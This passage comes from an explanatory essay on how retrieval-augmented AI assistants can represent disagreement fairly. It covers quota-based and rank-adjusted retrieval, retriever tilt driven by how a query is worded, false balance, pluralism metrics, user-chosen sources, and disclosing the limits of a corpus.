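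If the operator published a closed corpus, outsiders could inspect it much as they would a textbook. They would learn which views an assistant could draw on, but not which five passages it would use for a particular question. Wikipedia's editors can judge due weight by reading a finished article in full. Normally only the person who asked reads an assistant's answer, and that person may know nothing about the subject.

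Still, readers can question an assistant, which they can't do with a textbook. A student who notices the blank space beside the Second Amendment can't ask the book whether courts have allowed any gun laws. But a patron who suspects that the library's explanation is one-sided can ask the assistant to identify the people who opposed ending the fines and explain their arguments. The assistant can also put a difficult passage in simpler words and link each claim to a page the patron can open, while many textbooks give no source for individual sentences. If the assistant has a wide range of sources, a curious reader might learn more about a disagreement from a few questions than from a chapter that a state board took months to review.

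This advantage depends on what the assistant can retrieve. A follow-up question may bring up the councillor's column if the assistant can search the web, but an assistant with only the library's documents has to answer from the same forty files. A student who distrusts a textbook, by contrast, can open one by another author. The user also has to suspect that something is missing. Adair could spot 32 errors because the article was about his own life, but most people ask an assistant about things they don't already know.

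If a patron asks whether anyone opposed ending the fines and the library's assistant finds nothing, it might accurately answer, "The library's documents don't mention any opposition." The patron could easily take that to mean there wasn't any.

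## Can an assistant be built to represent disagreement fairly?

An assistant can't report a view that is missing from its documents. If the documents contain both sides, though, engineers can change how the assistant picks passages so that both sides reach the model. Three recent designs do this, each using a different definition of a fair selection.

### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues, who measured how one-sided documents shift an assistant's stance score, also built a remedy. It is a small program between the retriever and the generator:

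1. The retriever ranks the documents and returns the top 50.
2. A classifier labels each of the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question.
3. The program picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
4. If it can't fill a category, it looks further down, to rank 50. If that fails too, it fills the empty places with the highest-ranked documents left.
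5. It adds an instruction warning the generator that the documents may be unbalanced.

The program only limits how many places one side can take. It doesn't identify which documents somebody added to tilt the corpus. Labelling 20 passages takes about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor, compared with about six seconds for writing the answer.

To see which part of the remedy mattered, Yang and colleagues tested the quota and the instruction separately and together. These are the stance scores with the largest number of one-sided documents added:

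| Method | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five passages | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the effect. The combination also brought four other models to within 0.07 of zero. Two people who compared 49 pairs of answers from the unaltered corpus also thought the full method covered the arguments better.

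Search engines already have a way to avoid repetitive results, called maximal marginal relevance. It picks passages one at a time, scoring each as

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question − 0.5 × similarity to the closest passage already picked

This method rewards different wording rather than different opinions. Suppose the library's retriever has already picked "Late fines bring books back sooner." The opposing passage "Late fines do not bring books back sooner" might have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the first passage, so it would score −0.05. A second argument for fines, that they pay for new books, might have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 and score +0.10. The method would then pick the second argument for fines over the opposing passage. In the experiment, it did clearly worse than the quota when the added documents were opposed. When they were supportive, it scored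 +0.197, too close to the quota's +0.153 to distinguish the two.

The quota depends on correct labels. When supportive documents were added, the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen passages for 30.5% of the questions. For a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two passages as opposed because they attacked online voting in strong language, but they did so to defend the machines. As a result, the model received four passages for the machines and none against.

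The quota also works only if the search finds passages of each kind. On over-the-counter birth control, the classifier found no neutral passage in the top 50, so a third supporting passage filled the neutral place. Similarly, if the library's corpus doesn't include the councillor's column, the program will fill the opposing places with more of the library's own pages.

### Balancing a whole set of answers

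Zhao and colleagues aim for balance across all of an assistant's answers. Their formula predicts how far the answers will lean from the leaning of the passages at each rank and the model's own leaning. Their method, FARO, uses that prediction to choose passages. Its goal is to maximise

total relevance − λR²

where R is the predicted leaning and λ determines how much relevance to give up for balance. Because R depends on every question at once, FARO simplifies the problem by adjusting each passage's score separately:

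adjusted score = relevance − c × w × a

Here a is +1 or −1 depending on the passage's side, w is the weight of the rank it would occupy, and c is the strength of the correction, which can be positive or negative. FARO tries 81 values of c and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted leaning is within 0.1 of zero.

Suppose the library's answers lean towards the council, the top rank has a weight of 0.4, and c is 0.1. A passage that supports the council and has a relevance of 0.80 drops to 0.76. The councillor's column rises from 0.77 to 0.81 and takes the top place.

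With three passages per question, FARO moved Qwen's political leaning from −0.47 (liberal) to +0.05. The passages became somewhat less relevant, falling to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 the least. Llama needed a smaller correction, from −0.24 to −0.06, and lost almost no relevance. Gemma, which refused many questions, hardly changed. The leaning ended up within 0.1 of zero in 8 of 12 political tests and 9 of 12 gender tests.

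These results come from small models choosing between two answers. Qwen leans liberal by itself, so FARO has to compensate by giving it a conservative-leaning selection of sources. This evens out the answers, but a user who opened the sources would find them slanted.

A user also sees only one answer at a time, so balance across many answers may not make that one any fairer. Zhao and colleagues say that giving each answer equally often suits their test questions, which each have two equally plausible answers, but is not a general rule.

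### Preserving the spread of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon distinguish questions of fact from questions about people's opinions. More evidence should narrow the possible answers to a question of fact towards one, while on a question of opinion it should show more clearly how people divide, without removing the division. They argue that RAG systems treat both kinds as questions of fact and so present a consensus that doesn't exist.

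They measure the problem using the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose 60% of the posts in a sellers' forum oppose a new fee (−1) and 40% support it (+1), but 80% of the retrieved posts oppose it. To match the forum, 20% of the retrieved posts would have to move from −1 to +1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

One system uses a language model to process each document before indexing. For example, a post that praises delivery and complains about fees becomes two entries, each labelled with the opinion, its strength and some facts about the author. In tests on a sellers' forum and reviews of three hotels, this brought the spread of retrieved opinions 18% to 48% closer to the spread in the corpus. Five annotators, who didn't know which system had written which answer, preferred the new system's answers in 79.2%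 of 48 comparisons. However, the annotators were the researchers' colleagues, and the comparisons covered only the forum.

Such a system might promote fringe views. To avoid this, Agrawal and colleagues say it should represent views in proportion to how common they are. They acknowledge that this assumes the corpus is a fair sample of the people concerned. It may not be, for example if angry sellers post more than contented ones.

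### Why a balanced corpus may not be enough

The wording of a user's question can skew which documents are retrieved, even when the corpus has equal numbers on each side. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair phrased as a left-leaning reader might ask it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. In one pair, about raising the US federal minimum wage to $10.10 an hour, the left-leaning question was about how the rise would help low-income workers despite some job losses, and the right-leaning question was about job losses and harm to small businesses.

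They scored the top ten articles for each question as

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

All six retrievers favoured articles that matched the politics of the question. The average gap within a pair was 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one replacement for every four to nine pairs.

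The gap was larger for real questions from two political forums on Reddit, at 0.07 to 0.20 among the relevant articles. Part of it may arise because liberals and conservatives ask about different things, and the writers' political labels were guesses by language models. Some of the tilt is also appropriate, since a person who asks about costs to small businesses should get articles about those costs. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the answers changed. A quota for each side could correct a tilt this small, because it applies after the retriever has ranked the documents.

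An assistant built to represent disagreement fairly couldn't correct for what people choose to ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research universal health care, cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, or student debt. Each topic had 18 documents in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others a chatbot that retrieved from the same documents and answered neutrally.

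With the search page, queries favouring the participant's existing view outnumbered those against it by only 1.5 percentage points. With the chatbot the difference was 15 points, and with references added it was 16. Afterwards, chatbot users also more strongly preferred an article that agreed with them over one that didn't. However, their stated attitudes hardly changed, and their essays were no more one-sided than the search group's. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made queries even more one-sided. The chatbots ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, but newer models may not remove the tendency to ask leading questions, because it comes from people.

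### What should balance mean?

Each design depends on an assumption about how to divide space fairly among views. The quota gives two sides equal space, and FARO does the same across a set of questions. Agrawal and colleagues' system gives space according to public opinion, as far as the corpus reflects it. Wikipedia's due weight policy gives space according to prominence in reliable sources. A fourth possibility is to give space according to expert support.

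Suppose an assistant has ten sentences to answer each of two questions, one settled and one contested. The settled question is whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii or, as a false rumour claimed, in Kenya. The contested one is whether the United States should have raised its minimum wage to $10.10. Suppose also, for illustration, that 20% of the public believe the rumour, and that 60% of economists, 70% of the public and 40% of the reliable-source articles that take a side support the rise.

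| Rule | Sentences for Hawaii / Kenya | Sentences for / against the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Expert support | 10 / 0 | 6 / 4 |
| Public opinion | 8 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| Prominence in reliable sources | 10 / 0 | 4 / 6 |

An assistant that gave each side equal space, or space in proportion to public support, would give too much weight to the false rumour that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Weighting views by expert support avoids this error. Weighting them by prominence also avoids it, provided that prominence is measured by what reliable sources assert. Many of those sources covered the rumour, but mostly to say that it was wrong.

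On the minimum wage, the four rules give four different answers, and each has a weakness. The questions in Tang and colleagues' study cite official estimates that the rise would lift nearly a million people out of poverty and eliminate about 500,000 jobs. Economists can judge those estimates better than most people, but whether the gain is worth the loss isn't a question of economics. Public opinion is the right guide to what Americans think of the rise, but an assistant that followed it would give a good new argument no space until the argument had persuaded people. Prominence depends on which outlets count as reliable and whom their reporters quote. Equal space depends on how the positions are counted. If opponents divide into those who would keep the current minimum and those who would abolish it, three equal shares give them two thirds of the answer.

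No single rule works for both questions, or even for every part of the second, so it is better to handle the parts separately. The assistant can weigh the estimates by the evidence, then give each main position enough room for its best argument. It can also report how many economists or voters hold each position, without using those numbers to decide how much space each position gets.

### False balance

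False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a commentator who accepted that Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it was fine for others to keep questioning it. Reporters often make this mistake by extending the good practice of presenting both sides of a dispute about opinions to disputes about facts. The paper also cites research showing that a false claim can sway an audience even when the report includes a fact-check.

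A quota can create false balance because the classifier labels what a document argues, not whether it is right. Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search whether vaccines cause autism. If two of the top 50 pages claim that they do and 48 reject the idea, the quota puts those two pages among the five that the model reads. A closed corpus that experts have checked would contain no such pages, so the program would fill their places with other documents.

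Models don't necessarily produce false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none of the models retreated from the scientific consensus. Llama asserted it almost three times as strongly. A quota could partly undo this resistance by giving the model two passages for the wrong side and an instruction to be even-handed.

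The opposite mistake is to treat a contested question as settled. If an assistant tells every 42-year-old woman to start having mammograms because one expert panel recommends it, the assistant hides a disagreement between careful medical bodies.

### Who decides which questions are contested?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the topics came from ProCon's list, so its editors effectively decided which topics counted as disputed. Most operators have no such list, and a classifier that finds documents on both sides can't distinguish a real dispute from a manufactured one.

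*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models reflect different values, suggests checking an answer against a reference list of views that people actually support or consider defensible:

coverage = views in the answer that are on the list / all views on the list

validity = views in the answer that are on the list / all views in the answer

If the list has four views on late fines and an answer presents five views, three of them from the list, the answer's coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. An answer can reach full coverage by including every view anyone has ever held, but its validity will fall. According to the survey, the result also depends on who proposed the views on the list and who judged them defensible, so the formulas make the decision about which views to count visible but don't settle it.

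Asking users whether they feel represented doesn't establish whether an answer is fair either. Someone who believes that Obama was born in Kenya will feel unrepresented by any correct answer. The result also depends on the test. OP-Bench, a test of 60 questions, groups people by their opinions and estimates whether each person would feel that a whole answer represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead asks only whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's. An answer that gives the councillor's view in one sentence and otherwise praises the council might pass the second test and fail the first.

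A useful test of whether a question involves a value choice is whether people who accept the same evidence still disagree about it. They do on the minimum wage, because they weigh jobs and poverty differently, whereas people who dispute Obama's birthplace reject the evidence. Experts can also disagree about how strong the evidence is, as they do on breast cancer screening, and the assistant should report that dispute too. The operator has to make these judgments, but it can publish a list of the questions it treats as contested, perhaps five for a city library, with a reason for each so that outsiders can object.

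### Letting users choose the sources

An operator could avoid some of these judgments by letting users pick the sources, as the Chinese regulator's chatbot did with its seven databases. This works well when the user wants a particular perspective, as when a Catholic asks what the Church teaches. But people may choose sources that confirm what they already believe.

The user studies so far tested what people search for, not which sources they select, so they are only indirect evidence about this risk. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. For example, people who thought caffeine was healthy tended to search for its benefits, while those who didn't tended to search for its risks. The correlations between belief and search term were modest, from 0.13 to 0.34. In the studies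 that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had searched to confirm a belief, so most of the effect seems unintentional.

Asking people to be more careful helped only partly. In one experiment, participants searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 1.67 points. The difference fell to 0.87 when the researchers first asked participants to consider how the opposite search might have changed their minds.

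Changing the system had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer, and half got an answer that covered several perspectives. The second group had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards, and rated the answers just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung said the team still needs to find out when broader results could expose people to inaccurate content.

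A sensible compromise is to search all the sources by default and let users narrow them from a visible list. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) gives some support for showing the list. In its experiment, people looked for concerts, matches and other live events using filters, a chatbot or both. Those who were only browsing valued their choices less with the chatbot alone, while those looking for a particular artist or team did equally well with any of the three. The paper attributes the lower valuations partly to chatbot users never seeing a menu of what was available. A library patron who sees boxes marked "library", "council" and "local newspaper" learns that the newspaper is a possible source, even if she unticks it.

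### Saying what the corpus leaves out

Even a small operator could have its assistant state in its answers which documents it can search. If a patron asks whether anyone opposed ending late fines, the library's assistant could reply, "I can search only the library's own documents, which don't cover the council's debate. The local newspaper may have reported it." That is more informative than saying the documents mention no opposition.

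The operator has to write the first part of that reply, because the model receives only a few passages and has no record of which documents were never loaded. That part also needs to be in the text of the answer, where people will read it. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of displaying sources on 394 participants. The more prominent designs led people to hover over the sources more often, but few people clicked on them in any design.

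A brief caveat may not be enough, however. Leung and Urminsky also showed people ChatGPT's answers to leading questions, such as whether nuclear energy is good or bad. The answers acknowledged the other side, yet readers' beliefs followed the direction of the question, by about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics. If the library knows about the councillor's column but can't load it, the assistant should tell the patron what the councillor argued and where to read it.
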